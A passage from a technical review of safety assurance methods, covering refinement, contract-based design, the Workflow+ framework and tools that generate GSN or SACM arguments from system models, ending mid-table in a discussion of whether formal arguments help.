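Refinement is also more flexible than equality because it lets the data become more detailed. For the whole controller, the road and tyre data can be a single attribute of unspecified type. At a lower level, Fun1 needs specific values to calculate a braking distance, so the refined metamodel might split the attribute into a slipperiness coefficient, a type of road surface and several tyre parameters.

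Engineers connect the two levels by defining every element of the abstract metamodel in terms of the refined one. For example, they might define the single road attribute as the combination of slipperiness and surface type. A program can then use these definitions to convert data in the opposite direction, from refined to abstract, by combining or dropping details:

```
abstract input   ------ F ------>  abstract output
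      ^                                  ^
      | drop detail                      | drop detail
      |                                  |
refined input    ------ F' ----->  refined output
```

A refinement F' of a transformation F is correct if it meets three conditions:

- **Weaker precondition.** For every valid abstract input, there must be a valid refined input that converts back to it. If F accepts any road but F' accepts only paved ones, the refined controller cannot handle a gravel track that the original design covered.
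- **Stronger postcondition.** Every valid refined output must convert back to a valid abstract output. If F limits deceleration to 6 metres per second squared and F' controls the front and rear brakes separately, their combined effect must stay within that limit.
- **Commutativity.** Running F' on the refined input and then dropping detail must give the same result as running F on the abstract input.

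Commutativity is hard to reconcile with refinements that add information. The researchers imagine a "super-safe" controller that also uses data about the contact area between tyre and road to calculate the braking distance more precisely. Two situations that differ only in contact area are identical at the abstract level, so F gives the same output for both. If commutativity applies to both, F' cannot brake earlier in one than in the other, and the extra data is useless. The published definition requires commutativity for only one refined input per abstract input, so it does not constrain F' in the other situation. The abstract model of Vakili and colleagues avoids the problem by permitting a range of accelerations, any of which a refined design can use.

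The unfinished theory of control loops also affects the example, because the missing braking argument is about a loop. A block with a loop defines a relation between inputs and outputs rather than a function. Braking changes the distance and speed that the controller reads next, so engineers have to show that the car remains safe from one cycle to the next.

Because MTBA checks a finished design, its refinement steps reconstruct decisions that engineers have already made. The McMaster group later also applied refinement to safety engineering workflows in its Workflow+ framework. Other researchers had already used refinement to create the design.

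### Refinement in Event-B

Event-B is a formal modelling method in which a model consists of variables, events that change them, and invariants that every event must preserve. Engineers start with an abstract model and add detail step by step, proving that each new model refines the previous one. If they stated the safe distance as an invariant, they would have to prove that both passing q₁ on and braking preserve it, and the missing braking argument would show up as an unfinished proof. However, they would have to describe the car's continuous motion as a series of discrete events.

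In *Design Components*, Iliasov (2008) packaged Event-B refinement steps as reusable model transformations. One of them adds a recovery block, a standard design in which software switches to an alternative routine if a result fails a check. A tool applies the transformation to an abstract model to produce the next version of the design, and handles the correctness proofs automatically. These proofs are grounds for trusting only the model, because the real system may violate the model's assumptions.

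*From Requirements Engineering to Safety Assurance* describes a tool that links each safety requirement to the relevant parts of an Event-B model and to a fragment of the safety case. A proof that an event preserves an invariant can then serve as evidence for the corresponding claim.

Even with these links, the invariant may not express what the requirement means. An engineer who translated "keep a safe distance" as "keep more than 50 metres away" could prove the invariant and still have an unsafe car. In a thesis on the same approach, Prokhorova says that translating informal requirements into formal language is one of the main obstacles, along with the amount of work it takes to model complex systems formally.

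### Refinement between contracts

In contract-based design, engineers attach a contract to each component and check whether the contracts at one level refine those above. Naik, Pinto and Nuzzo (2024), in *Contract-Based Hierarchical Modeling and Traceability of Heterogeneous Requirements*, give the standard definition. A contract with assumptions A₁ and guarantees G₁ refines one with A₂ and G₂ if

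A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

The refined contract must accept every situation that the original accepts and allow no behaviour that the original forbids. These conditions correspond to the weaker precondition and the stronger postcondition in MTBA. Contract refinement has no equivalent of commutativity, so a refined component may use additional data as long as its behaviour satisfies the guarantees.

Different levels often use different kinds of mathematics. A mission plan might list events in order, while a controller specification describes speeds over continuous time. Naik and colleagues translate between them by rounding assumptions to a narrower range and guarantees to a wider one. Suppose the detailed level measures distance exactly and the abstract level rounds it down to whole metres. If a component assumes a distance of at least 1.7 but less than 5 metres, the abstract contract can include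 only 2, 3 and 4, because 1 would also cover distances below 1.7 metres. If the same range is a guarantee, the abstract contract must include 1 as well, because the distance could be 1.8 metres. Rounding this way prevents the check from accepting a false refinement.

Naik and colleagues tested their method on requirements for three lunar rovers driving in formation. Under the mission-level requirements, the rovers must always drive in the right direction. The more detailed requirements limited their maximum speed, sideways drift and spacing, among other things, but did not forbid reversing. In a simulation that satisfied all of the detailed requirements, all three rovers rolled backwards between 115 and 230 seconds after the start. The detailed requirements therefore did not refine the mission requirements, much as the component requirements in the cruise control example did not imply the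 safety claim. A simulation can expose a failed refinement, but one without failures would not prove that the refinement holds.

Researchers have also used contracts to organise the assurance case itself. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) recommends one module of the case for each component and one for each refinement between contracts. For the cruise control system, this would mean eight modules for the basic components and four for the steps that combine them. The modules use GSN, so the notation allows the division of a system to be kept separate from the reasoning about it, although MTBA's inventors criticised GSN users for mixing the two. *Hierarchical Contract-Based Synthesis for Assurance Cases* presents a method that automatically assembles assurance cases from a library of known refinements. The library also preserves the knowledge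 of the experts who build it.

Contracts can also hold with a certain probability. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025) analysed a simulated emergency braking system with separate contracts for perception, control and the brake actuator. If one contract holds with a probability of at least 99% and another with at least 96%, both hold together with at least 99 + 96 − 100 = 95%. They wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, that the component contracts imply that the car keeps its distance. The proof used simplified physics, but it covered the step from braking to keeping a safe distance, which the 2018 deduction leaves out.

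The camera, one of the three distance sensors, had no guarantee, but the manufacturers' assumed guarantees for the radar and laser covered 35% of situations, so Vin and colleagues could concentrate their tests on the rest. After eight hours of simulation, they showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as a whole. Splitting the argument therefore improved the result, but the higher figure still allows a failure in about one case in 18 and applies only to the simulator, where simple models with added errors replaced real sensors.

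Some contract-based arguments extend down to source code. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents Accord, a tool that builds machine-checked assurance cases to show that C libraries meet their requirements. The test cases range from linked lists to cryptographic software, and the requirements include memory safety and correct results. A similar proof for the cruise control software could show that Fun2's code makes the right comparison, but engineers would still need other evidence that the sensor readings err on the safe side and that the brakes respond in time.

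## Workflow+: modelling the safety engineering process

A proof can show that a car keeps its distance if its sensor errors stay within certain limits, but somebody has to establish those limits, and somebody else has to check that work. In 2019 the McMaster group made this kind of work the main subject of its models with a new framework, Workflow+. The framework describes safety engineering activities together with their input and output data. The safety claim follows from constraints on that description.

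### From system data to the process behind it

Certification has traditionally relied on two approaches. One is to check that the manufacturer followed a prescribed process. This is practical because each step either happened or did not, but it shows only indirectly that the product is safe. The other is to measure the product itself, which the McMaster researchers consider insufficient because no list of safety attributes is complete.

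Diskin and colleagues also doubt that better mathematics will remove the difficulty. In their 2019 paper, they point out that any proof of safety rests on assumptions and cannot establish that those assumptions fit reality. Showing that they do takes further reasoning with its own assumptions, and so on without end. Years of service by many copies of a product would be more convincing, but a new product has no such record. Engineers have traditionally responded by changing proven designs a little at a time, which the researchers admit is difficult with autonomous driving.

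They therefore chose the process as their foundation and included checks on the product among its steps. MTBA had already moved towards modelling the process, since its function f covered hazard analysis by people. But the 2018 paper modelled the flow of data and not the argument, and it used block diagrams that treat a block's inputs and outputs as separate data. In safety engineering, an output is usually a fact about an input. For example, a fault tree analysis takes a hazard and a protection system, and returns the probability that the hazard occurs with the system in place. Workflow+ records the link between the probability and the hazard, and the "plus" in its name refers to such links.

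### Two conditions for acceptable safety

Under the 2019 definition, a system X is acceptably safe for a given use and environment if the manufacturer's safety engineering process (SEP) meets two conditions:

- The process is acceptably well defined for systems similar to X.
- The manufacturer has carried it out acceptably well for X.

To make these conditions checkable, Diskin and colleagues use three models and require two relations between them:

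```
Wf_exe(X)  -- instance of -->  Wf_SEP  -- refines -->  Wf_Norm

record of the                  process as the          what standards, laws
work on X                      company defines it      and experts require
```

Suppose the norms require a hazard analysis by a qualified team and an independent review. The shuttle company might define this as a workshop with at least three engineers and a checklist, followed by a review from another department. The record for the shuttle would contain the engineers' names, the hazards they found and the reviewer's verdict. If only two engineers attended, the record is not a valid instance of the company's process. If the company's process omits the independent review, it does not refine the norms, even if everyone followed it.

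Unlike checking an instance against a metamodel, checking that a process refines the norms is not routine, because Diskin and colleagues leave the exact definition of this refinement to future work. They suggest 2018 work on the refinement of model transformations as a starting point. The model of the norms is also partly hypothetical, because manufacturers must follow many documents that overlap and sometimes contradict each other, and someone would have to merge them into one consistent workflow. Readers can interpret even a single standard, such as ISO 26262, differently.

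### Recovering the data flow of a GSN example

To show how the framework works, the researchers took a small safety case for a control system from the GSN standard's 2011 and 2018 versions. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
G1  The control system is acceptably safe
 |
 +- G2  The design eliminates or sufficiently mitigates
 |  |   all identified hazards
 |  +- S1  Argue over each hazard   [A1: we have identified all hazards]
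 |      +- G4  H1 cannot occur                 Sn1: formal verification
 |      +- G5  H2's probability < 10^-6        Sn2: fault tree analysis
 |      +- G6  H3's probability < its target   Sn2: (the same node)
 |
 +- G3  Software development matches the hazards' safety levels
    +- S2  Argue over each level    [J1: the levels are correct]
        +- G7  Primary protection system, level 4      Sn3
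        +- G8  Secondary protection system, level 2    Sn4
```

The safety levels are safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The diagram mentions several activities, including hazard analysis and the development of the protection systems, but no arrow shows which activity uses the results of which. Diskin and colleagues added those arrows from their knowledge of how such work normally proceeds. For H2, the data flow runs as follows:

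1. The hazard analysis produces the hazards H1, H2 and H3, each with a safety level.
2. Engineers divide them into two groups, with H1 and H2 at level 4 and H3 at level 2.
3. Engineers develop the primary protection system for the level 4 group.
4. The fault tree analysis takes H2 and the primary protection system, and returns a probability, p₂.
5. A program compares p₂ with the target of 10⁻⁶, which comes from a separate document on tolerable risk.

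H2 counts as sufficiently mitigated if p₂ is 4 × 10⁻⁷, but not if it is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Comparing p₂ with the target is trivial, but the conclusion depends on the knowledge of the people who set the target. Workflow+ therefore separates the comparison from what it means for safety. For H1, it likewise separates any report from a formal verification tool that the system can't reach a hazardous state from the question of whether the design has eliminated the hazard.

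### Reviews and validity flags

In Workflow+, a review follows each process whose results need human judgement, such as the choice of level 2 for H3. The reviewer looks at the inputs and outputs, who did the work and when, and then sets an attribute called `valid?` to true or false. A metamodel constraint requires this attribute to be true. The control system example needs six reviews. Comparing a probability with its target needs no review because a program does it.

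Since the same review pattern recurs throughout a safety case, the researchers describe a review once, in a separate small metamodel, and insert it wherever the main metamodel marks a need for one. They borrowed the idea from aspect-oriented programming, in which programmers write the code for a recurring task, such as logging, once and insert it at many points in a program.

Assessing a safety level takes judgement, but the flags let a program check whether a reviewer has approved it. A mistaken approval also satisfies the constraint. If the reviewer accepts level 2 for H3 when it should be level 4, the record will still conform to the metamodel, but the protection system will be too weak.

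### Deriving the top claim

The researchers then combine the constraints step by step until they reach the claim that the system is safe. Some constraints concern structure, such as the rule that every hazard belongs to exactly one group:

```
          occursIn   1                protectedBy   1
Hazard ---------------> HazardGroup ------------------> ProtectionSystem
```

If every hazard belongs to one group and every group has one protection system, it follows that every hazard has one protection system. In OCL, this derived constraint could read:

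```
context Hazard inv: self.occursIn.protectedBy->size() = 1
```

Other constraints require a review to have approved the result. The claim that every hazard has the right level and group, for instance, combines two structural constraints with two validity flags. The whole derivation, leaving out the lowest levels, has this shape:

```
The system is safe
 +- The team has identified every hazard
 +- The system is protected against every identified hazard
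     +- Every hazard has a suitable protection system
     |   +- Every hazard has the right level and group
     |   +- Every group has a properly developed protection system
     +- Every such protection has passed verification and review
```

This derivation refers only to types such as Hazard and ProtectionSystem, not to H1 or the primary protection system. It carries over to a particular system because of the way Diskin and colleagues define a sound step. A step is sound if every instance that satisfies the constraints so far also satisfies the new one. If I is an instance that satisfies all the constraints originally written into the metamodel (C_given), and every step is sound, then I must also satisfy the top claim (C_top):

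C_given ⊨ C_top and I ⊨ C_given ⇒ I ⊨ C_top

The experts therefore build the derivation once, and each project only has to show that its own record satisfies the given constraints. Suppose the team for the control system finds a new hazard, H4. Until they assign it to a group, the record violates a constraint and the top claim no longer follows. Once they put H4 in the level 2 group, the link to the secondary protection system is derived automatically. They still have to verify that this system protects against H4 and get a reviewer to approve the result, but they don't need a new argument.

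### Faults in the standard's example

When Diskin and colleagues compared the two arguments, they found that the GSN diagram did not match its own data flow. For example, the diagram attaches assumption A1, that the team has identified all hazards, to strategy S1. Goal G2 covers only identified hazards, so it can be true even if the team overlooked one. The assumption is needed one level higher, where G2 and G3 are supposed to establish that the whole system is safe. The researchers fixed this by adding a strategy under G1 and moving A1 there. They could also have deleted the word "identified" from G2. In the shuttle argument at the start of this report, the assumption does belong under S1, because that S1 leads directly to the top goal.

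The diagram also shows G2 and G3 as separate branches, although much of G2 depends on G3. The fault tree analysis for H3 uses the design of the secondary protection system, and G8, in the G3 branch, covers that system's development. If an assessor finds that its developers did poor work, the probability under G6 may be wrong too, but no arrow leads from G8 to G6. Workflow+ therefore places the claim that corresponds to G3 inside the branch for G2. G1 needs both goals, so this doesn't change whether G1 holds, but it matters to anyone tracing the effects of a mistake.

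A smaller fault is that G5 and G6 share one solution, Sn2. Analysts might carry out the fault tree analysis correctly for H2 and incorrectly for H3, so each analysis needs its own record and review. The shared node makes sense only as a type of evidence, and the researchers cite it as an example of GSN mixing up types and instances.

These corrections are reasonable, and the misplaced assumption went unnoticed in a popular standard for eight years. But the corrections come from one simple diagram, which the researchers accept was meant mainly to demonstrate the notation. Another expert might have restored some of the missing links differently. Diskin and colleagues go much further, concluding that GSN safety cases "fake logical inference" and create a false sense of confidence. They expect such faults to accumulate in large industrial cases but did not examine any.

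### A reply on behalf of GSN

GSN users could reply that the diagram is a view for readers and was never meant to hold all the data behind a safety case. A reader who wants to know why the system is safe may not want to see every input to every fault tree. Authors can store the links elsewhere, for example in SACM. Annable, who helped develop Workflow+, describes SACM as more expressive than GSN.

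This reply works for the missing data flow, since a GSN diagram on top of a well-linked SACM model could give an assessor both a readable argument and a way to trace it. It works less well for the misplaced assumption, which is a fault in the argument itself. A data format can also allow links without requiring authors to add them. A Workflow+ metamodel can require a link between each hazard and its protection system, and a program will report an error if one is missing. A company could write similar constraints for its SACM models, but it would be doing much of the modelling that Workflow+ calls for.

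### How much the derivation proves

Diskin and colleagues concede that many of their inference steps are close to tautologies. The last step is that a system is safe if the team has identified all hazards and protected the system against each one. If a hazard is by definition anything that can make the system unsafe, this is true but contains no information about engineering. Several other steps merely define a claim as the combination of the claims below it.

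The last step has real content only if it is read as a claim about work, namely that the system will be safe if people carry out the hazard analysis and the protection against hazards properly. That claim could be false, for example if the method of hazard analysis regularly misses hazards that arise when two vehicles interact. Engineers have to justify it from experience and expert opinion. The same applies whenever they divide a process into smaller ones. Splitting hazard analysis into brainstorming and a comparison with similar vehicles helps only if there is reason to believe that the two together find the hazards.

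The tree therefore serves mainly to justify the definition of the process. The researchers admit that the Workflow+ formalism does not supply that justification, and they rely on the link to the norms instead. A process deserves trust if it reflects collective experience with similar systems, and if experts have analysed whatever is new about X and amended the process accordingly. The norms must also be justified, again by experience and best practice.

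This weakens the comparison with GSN, because the Workflow+ tree can give the same misleading impression of proof that its inventors criticise in GSN. Autonomous vehicles are also hardest to assure here, because the definition relies on experience with "systems similar to X", and a company building one of the first driverless shuttles has few similar systems to learn from.

### From theory to a tool

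The 2019 paper claims that Workflow+ helps with all seven challenges that practitioners described to Cheng and colleagues, although work on a tool had not yet started. The evidence since then comes from the framework's own developers, mostly through their work with a carmaker.

In the 2020 conference tutorial *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, Annable, Askarpour and colleagues report applying the framework to safety-critical components of autonomous vehicles. Their industrial partners said that the framework could systematically describe companies' ad hoc safety processes and made changes easier to trace. Chiang (2021) then developed an editor for Workflow+ models in a master's thesis.

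*Generating Assurance Cases Using Workflow+ Models* (Annable, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) explains how to obtain an assurance case from the models and discusses an initial evaluation in practice. Experts first describe the process and its constraints in a metamodel, and write the argument that these constraints support. The metamodel then serves as a template. Engineers record their work in an instance of the metamodel as they carry out the process, and the constraints determine which claims in the template hold for their system.

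Some steps need no human judgement. ISO 26262, for instance, requires engineers to rate the severity of a hazardous event, how often vehicles are exposed to the situation, and how well a driver can control it. A program can then look up the required safety level, from A to D, in a table. Reviewers have to check each rating, but once someone has shown that the program is correct, they do not have to review its results.

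*Lessons Learned Building a Tool for Workflow+* (Annable, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes tools the group built on the Eclipse software platform with a large carmaker. The slides for *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024) name General Motors as the group's partner. The slides also explain that an instance may be spread over spreadsheets, Simulink models and other engineering tools, so a company need not move all its data into a new format.

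The slides also show how much remained to be done. Each process had its own fragment of argument, but the framework left engineers to decide how to join the fragments into a case for the whole system. This is awkward for a group that criticises GSN as ad hoc. The researchers were considering a top-level structure based on the Overarching Properties, a scheme developed for aviation. Its three properties are intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the system implements that behaviour) and innocuity (nothing else in the system could cause unacceptable harm). In May 2024 the researchers still listed semi-automatic argument generation among the features they were adding, so people were doing at least part of that work.

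Engineers may also misunderstand the models. Diskin and colleagues had expected Workflow+ to be easy for engineers to understand and to avoid the ambiguity of natural language. However, *Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models* (Paige, Polack and colleagues, 2022) reports several cases in which domain experts and Workflow+ users interpreted a model differently. An argument derived correctly from such a model may still not describe the process the experts had in mind.

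### Contracts for activities

Paige and colleagues also address a gap they found during a project with an industrial partner. The constraints in Workflow+ apply to the finished record, so they can't specify when an activity may start or when it is complete. A team could start combining hazards with driving situations before anyone had reviewed the list of hazards, simply because the data were available.

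Their solution is to give each activity a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. These resemble the contracts for components in the previous section, but they apply to people's work. In simplified OCL, the contract for identifying hazards could read:

```
context HazardIdentification
pre:  self.itemDefinition.functionalBehaviour->notEmpty()
post: self.hazardSet.noHazardMissing = true
```

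The team can't start until the item definition, which describes the system under analysis, lists at least one function. It hasn't finished until a reviewer has confirmed that no hazard is missing. This completeness review also has a contract, which requires another reviewer to have approved each hazard first. Suppose the shuttle team lists three hazards and the other reviewer rejects H3 because it describes a broken part rather than a vehicle-level danger. The completeness review then has to wait, and a tool could show the team that H3 is the reason.

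A review's postcondition requires only a verdict, which may be negative. Otherwise a reviewer could complete the review only by approving the work.

Contracts cannot make the verdict certain. Paige and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing but obtainable information, from aleatory uncertainty, which further work cannot remove. If the brake design is undecided, some hazards may be unclear, and a stricter contract could delay the completeness review until the design is settled. But nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, or that a description of the operating environment includes everything relevant. Paige and colleagues write that accidents with self-driving cars typically happen in situations their designers had not foreseen. They recommend that a safety case acknowledge each such uncertainty and explain what the company has done to reduce its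 effects.

### Keeping system detail out of the argument

A derivation that refers only to types also affects how much an argument should say about a particular system. The developers found that system details cluttered their arguments and made them harder to reuse. In *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) present principles for structuring system information for use in an argument. They identify two main obstacles to sound and understandable cases: the habit of including unnecessary system details and the lack of a workable systematic method for generating cases.

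According to the 2024 slides, for example, the details of how a design mitigates a hazard belong in the hazard analysis, and the argument should record only the results and the properties the analysts checked. Likewise, a test plan and its results belong in the test documentation, while the argument can state that every test was adequately planned and passed. Contexts and assumptions, which GSN places in the main diagram, move into small local arguments between an item of evidence and the lowest claim that rests on it.

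The same principle changes the form of the claims. If the shuttle has 40 hazards, the hazard-log transformation described earlier would produce a separate goal for each one. The McMaster group would instead use a single claim that the design sufficiently mitigates every hazard in the log. When an analyst adds a 41st hazard, the wording stays the same, and a program only has to check whether the claim still holds. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (Annable et al., 2024) shows how the group also uses the traceability links behind such claims to analyse the effects of design changes.

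Annable and colleagues say that nothing is lost, because an assessor can follow the links to the details. The information is still there, but it may get less attention. An assessor reading 40 separate goals may notice that one hazard rests on a much weaker test than the others. If a single claim replaces those goals, the assessor sees only that all 40 passed and has to open the evidence to find the weak test.

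## Generating the argument from system models

In Workflow+, experts write the argument into a template, and a program checks whether the template's constraints hold for a particular system. Other researchers have built programs that generate the argument from a design model. Some fill in a pattern, and others search the model for a way to support a claim.

### Patterns and weaving models

An argument pattern is a reusable argument with placeholders for system-specific details, as in "The design sufficiently mitigates {hazard}". A pattern can also mark a part that the author must repeat, such as once per hazard, or offer a choice between two lines of argument. Kelly and McDermid introduced patterns for safety cases in 1997. Engineers usually fill them in by hand from design documents.

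Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, in *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, automated this work. Their program takes the pattern, the system models and a weaving model, which links each placeholder to a type of element in the system's metamodel. It then follows four steps:

1. Find the parts of the pattern that contain placeholders.
2. Look up in the weaving model which type of element fills each placeholder.
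3. Query the system models for elements of that type, and count them if the pattern calls for repetition.
4. Create a goal for each element, add the arrows, and save the result as a GSN model that people can open in an editor.

They tried it on a controller that encrypts messages from a protected network, called red, before they reach an outside network, called black. No unencrypted message content may get through. A component called crypto encrypts the content, and another called bypass passes on the headers, which the outside network needs for routing. A simplified version of their pattern looks like this:

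```
G1  {system} enforces its security policy
 +- G2  The trusted components behave as the architecture requires
 |   +- G3  {trusted component} enforces its local policy
 |          (repeat for each trusted component)
 +- G4  The composition of {system} guarantees the policy
```

Suppose the architecture model lists four software components, red, black, crypto and bypass, and marks only crypto and bypass as trusted. The weaving model links {system} to the system element and {trusted component} to any software component with that mark. The program finds two matches, so it creates G3 twice:

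```
G1  The crypto controller enforces its security policy
 +- G2  The trusted components behave as the architecture requires
 |   +- G3.1  crypto enforces its local policy
 |   +- G3.2  bypass enforces its local policy
 +- G4  The composition of the crypto controller guarantees the policy
```

G3.1, G3.2 and G4 still need support, which can come from more detailed patterns and eventually from evidence. As with the hazard-log transformation, the next run adds a goal for any new trusted component. The weaving model needs no editing because it refers only to types.

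The result depends on the marks in the model. If an engineer forgot to mark bypass as trusted, the program would create a goal only for crypto. The argument would look complete, but nobody would have to show that bypass does not send message content out along with the headers.

Most real arguments draw on several models. A claim about a component's failures might take the component from the architecture, the type of error from an error model, and the consequences from a failure modes and effects analysis, which is a table of the ways a component can fail. The failure modes in that table must match the error types in the error model. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue in *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation* that engineers must record such dependencies explicitly, completely and correctly. If a model is missing, the program leaves that model's placeholders empty, which shows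 the safety team where information is lacking.

An alternative is to fill patterns from a table, as the AdvoCATE tool from NASA's Ames Research Center does. Reviewing these methods in *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering*, Yan, Foster and Habli (2021) point out that people must update the mapping between table and pattern by hand whenever the design changes. Weaving avoids these manual updates but works only on data with a metamodel. Hazard lists are often spreadsheets without one, so a case generated by weaving tends to lack its upper part, where the argument moves from hazards to safety requirements.

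### Resolute: an argument found by proof search

Resolute is a language and tool that engineers at Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed for unmanned aircraft. It works on models in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), which describes a system's hardware, software and connections. In *Resolute*, Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) replace the pattern with logical rules. Each rule gives sufficient conditions for a claim. The tool searches for a proof of the top claim from these rules and the model, and any proof it finds is the assurance case.

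One of their top claims is that an aircraft's motor controller receives messages only from the ground station. Part of the argument is that every message except sensor data must pass through a component called Decrypt. In plain form, the two rules for this are:

```
Component x receives only messages that pass Decrypt
  IF every connection into x
     carries sensor data, or
     carries only messages that pass Decrypt

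Connection c carries only messages that pass Decrypt
  IF nothing can alter the data on c, and
     c starts at Decrypt, or at a component that
     receives only messages that pass Decrypt
```

The rules refer to each other, so the tool can trace the data backwards through the model:

```
Decrypt --> Telemetry --> Navigation --> Motor control
                              ^
                              |
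                           Sensors
```

The connection into the motor controller starts at the navigation component, so the tool has to prove the first claim for navigation as well. Navigation receives sensor data and input from telemetry, which gets its messages from Decrypt. Given proof that nothing alters the data on the way, every branch succeeds.

Gacek and colleagues then ran the same rules on a model in which a radio controller could send commands to navigation without going through Decrypt. Resolute could not prove the claim about the radio controller, so the claims above it failed too, up to the top claim about the motor controller. The tool puts an exclamation mark next to each failed claim, and an engineer can jump from a claim to the relevant part of the model.

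A claim can fail even when the design is sound. Under one rule, a process's memory counts as protected if the process runs on seL4, a small operating system kernel with a formal proof of its security. If a process runs on another operating system that also protects memory, the claim fails until someone writes a rule for that system. Resolute therefore does not allow an argument to use a claim's failure as evidence that the claim is false.

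A claim's success also depends on the rules. If an engineer wrote a rule that accepted an operating system with no memory protection, Resolute would apply it like any other. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot evaluate the rules and that experts still have to review them.

Very few of the rules needed changes when the developers moved from a simplified aircraft model to the real one, which had seven times as many software components. The two rules above did need changes, because data in the real aircraft flowed in loops. If two components send messages to each other, the claim about each depends on the claim about the other, and the search never reaches a starting point. The developers instead computed the set of all components that messages can reach without passing through Decrypt, and then showed that none of these has access to the motor controller.

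### Changing the design and the argument together

Resolute checks a design that engineers have already drawn. In a later project for the US defence research agency DARPA, Rockwell Collins's successor, Collins Aerospace, linked the argument to changes in the design. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting toolset, BriefCASE, which includes model transformations that make an AADL architecture more secure. According to Collins Aerospace's slides for *Take a SEAT*, the project used Resolute for structural properties and to link results from different proof systems.

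The example is a surveillance drone whose mission computer originally had four software components, including a radio and an older flight planner. Analysis tools checked the model for weaknesses and suggested requirements, and the engineers added seven of them. One required command messages from the ground station to be well formed. BriefCASE turned this requirement into an undeveloped goal in the assurance case.

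To meet the goal, an engineer chooses the filter transformation and specifies which messages are acceptable. The tool inserts a filter into the architecture, connects it, and gives it a contract to pass only well-formed messages. The same transformation adds a strategy, context and evidence to the goal. A model checker then tests whether the contracts of neighbouring components fit together, and another tool generates the filter's code with a proof that the code satisfies the contract.

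Each goal covers only a narrow property, however. A well-formed flight plan can still lead into forbidden airspace, so the engineers also added a monitor that raises an alert about such plans. Without a requirement for this monitor, the argument for the filters would still have been complete, but the drone could have entered forbidden airspace.

The finished drone software withstood a variety of cyber attacks in a demonstration. In the talk *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, Cofer reports that engineers also used BriefCASE on a military helicopter, to build a secure gateway between wireless devices and the existing avionics. Slides by Hardin (2025) show that Resolute rules can also check AADL models against modelling guidelines.

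### Starting from the hazard table

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2022) address the missing upper part of the argument in *Model-Based Generation of Hazard-Driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases*. Their first program converts a hazard spreadsheet into a model and records how its entries relate. A second program turns this model into a SACM assurance case, with claims about each hazard supported by claims about its causes, the safety requirements for each cause, and the verification of each requirement.

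Some requirements apply to every part of a design that meets a condition. For these, the analyst writes the keyword "Query" in the spreadsheet, and a third program searches the design model. The researchers tested this on an underwater vehicle with a safety controller that switches between four modes. One requirement was that a human operator must be able to take control from any other mode. The program found the three other modes and generated a claim for each:

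| Generated claim | Evidence found in the model |
|---|---|
| The main operating mode has a transition to operator control on request | Transition t2 |
| The high caution mode has such a transition | Transition t3 |
| The collision avoidance mode has such a transition | Transition t17 |

The query does not fully establish that the system meets the requirement, because it checks only for a transition with the right trigger and destination. A transition can also have a condition, for example that the vehicle is moving slowly. The operator's request would then have no effect at high speed, but the query would still supply evidence for the claim. A model checker can examine such behaviour, and Yan and colleagues also generate some of the properties for it to check.

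Analysts have to fill in the spreadsheet with predefined terms so that the programs can interpret it. Yan and colleagues expect the method to save work overall, but they did not measure the effort. They also built the case only for the safety controller, which contains no machine learning, although the vehicle's route planner does use it. *ACCESS* (2024) presents a later SACM tool, also tested on an underwater vehicle, that can re-evaluate a case with data from operation.

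### A model car with neural networks

In *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020) included learned components in their assurance case for a small radio-controlled car, which uses neural networks to detect obstacles and steer. The claim was that the car's emergency braking keeps it a safe distance behind another car.

Their method uses no pattern. Developers first fill an evidence store, a table that lists a claim, a type of evidence and the necessary assumptions for each component. The tool then builds the argument by repeating three operations:

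- **Seal** searches the store for evidence that supports a goal directly. If it finds enough, the branch ends there.
- **Expand** applies if there is no such evidence. It splits the goal into subgoals for the components on which the function depends, according to the architecture model.
- **Link** reuses evidence or finished branches from elsewhere in the argument.

The tool found no direct evidence for the braking claim, so it split the claim into detecting the obstacle, measuring its distance and applying the brakes. Distance measurement depends on a laser scanner, which had test results, so the tool stopped expanding that branch. After six iterations, every branch ended in evidence.

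In the branch for obstacle detection, the tool found no evidence for the neural network that detects obstacles, so it expanded the goal to the camera that supplies the network's input and ended the branch with tests of the camera. But a camera can take a perfect picture of the car ahead while the network fails to recognise it. The evidence store lists software tests as the type of evidence for the network, but the published argument does not use them. Expand treats "component A needs component B" as if it meant "evidence about B supports a claim about A".

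The confidence scores have a similar problem. Experts score the evidence, and the tool passes the scores up the argument. A goal that needs all of its subgoals gets the lowest of their scores, and a goal that needs only one gets the highest. The researchers write that braking must work both when the car ahead is stationary and when it is moving, but they join the two cases with OR. With scores of 0.8 for a stationary car and 0.3 for a moving one, the top claim would get 0.8. When several pieces of evidence could support a goal, the tool picks the one with the highest score, so a poor test result may never appear in the argument.

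Ramakrishna and colleagues state that their tool significantly reduces time and human effort, but they give no measurements. The tool's parts were not yet fully integrated, and developers still had to write the top claim, link evidence to components, state the assumptions and decide when evidence was sufficient.

### Do formal and generated arguments help?

The best-known objection to such work concerns formal arguments, whose claims or structure follow a precise logic or syntax. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formal arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. He also questioned whether the errors that machines can detect are common enough to matter.

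A proof checker can detect errors of form, such as using a conclusion as one of its own premises, but not errors of meaning. In Graydon's example, a program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river from the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. The logic is valid, but the premises use "bank" in two different senses.

An earlier study by Greenwell and colleagues had found 45 errors in three real safety arguments. None was strictly an error of form, and Graydon explains how each kind could survive a machine check:

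| Error | Instances | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
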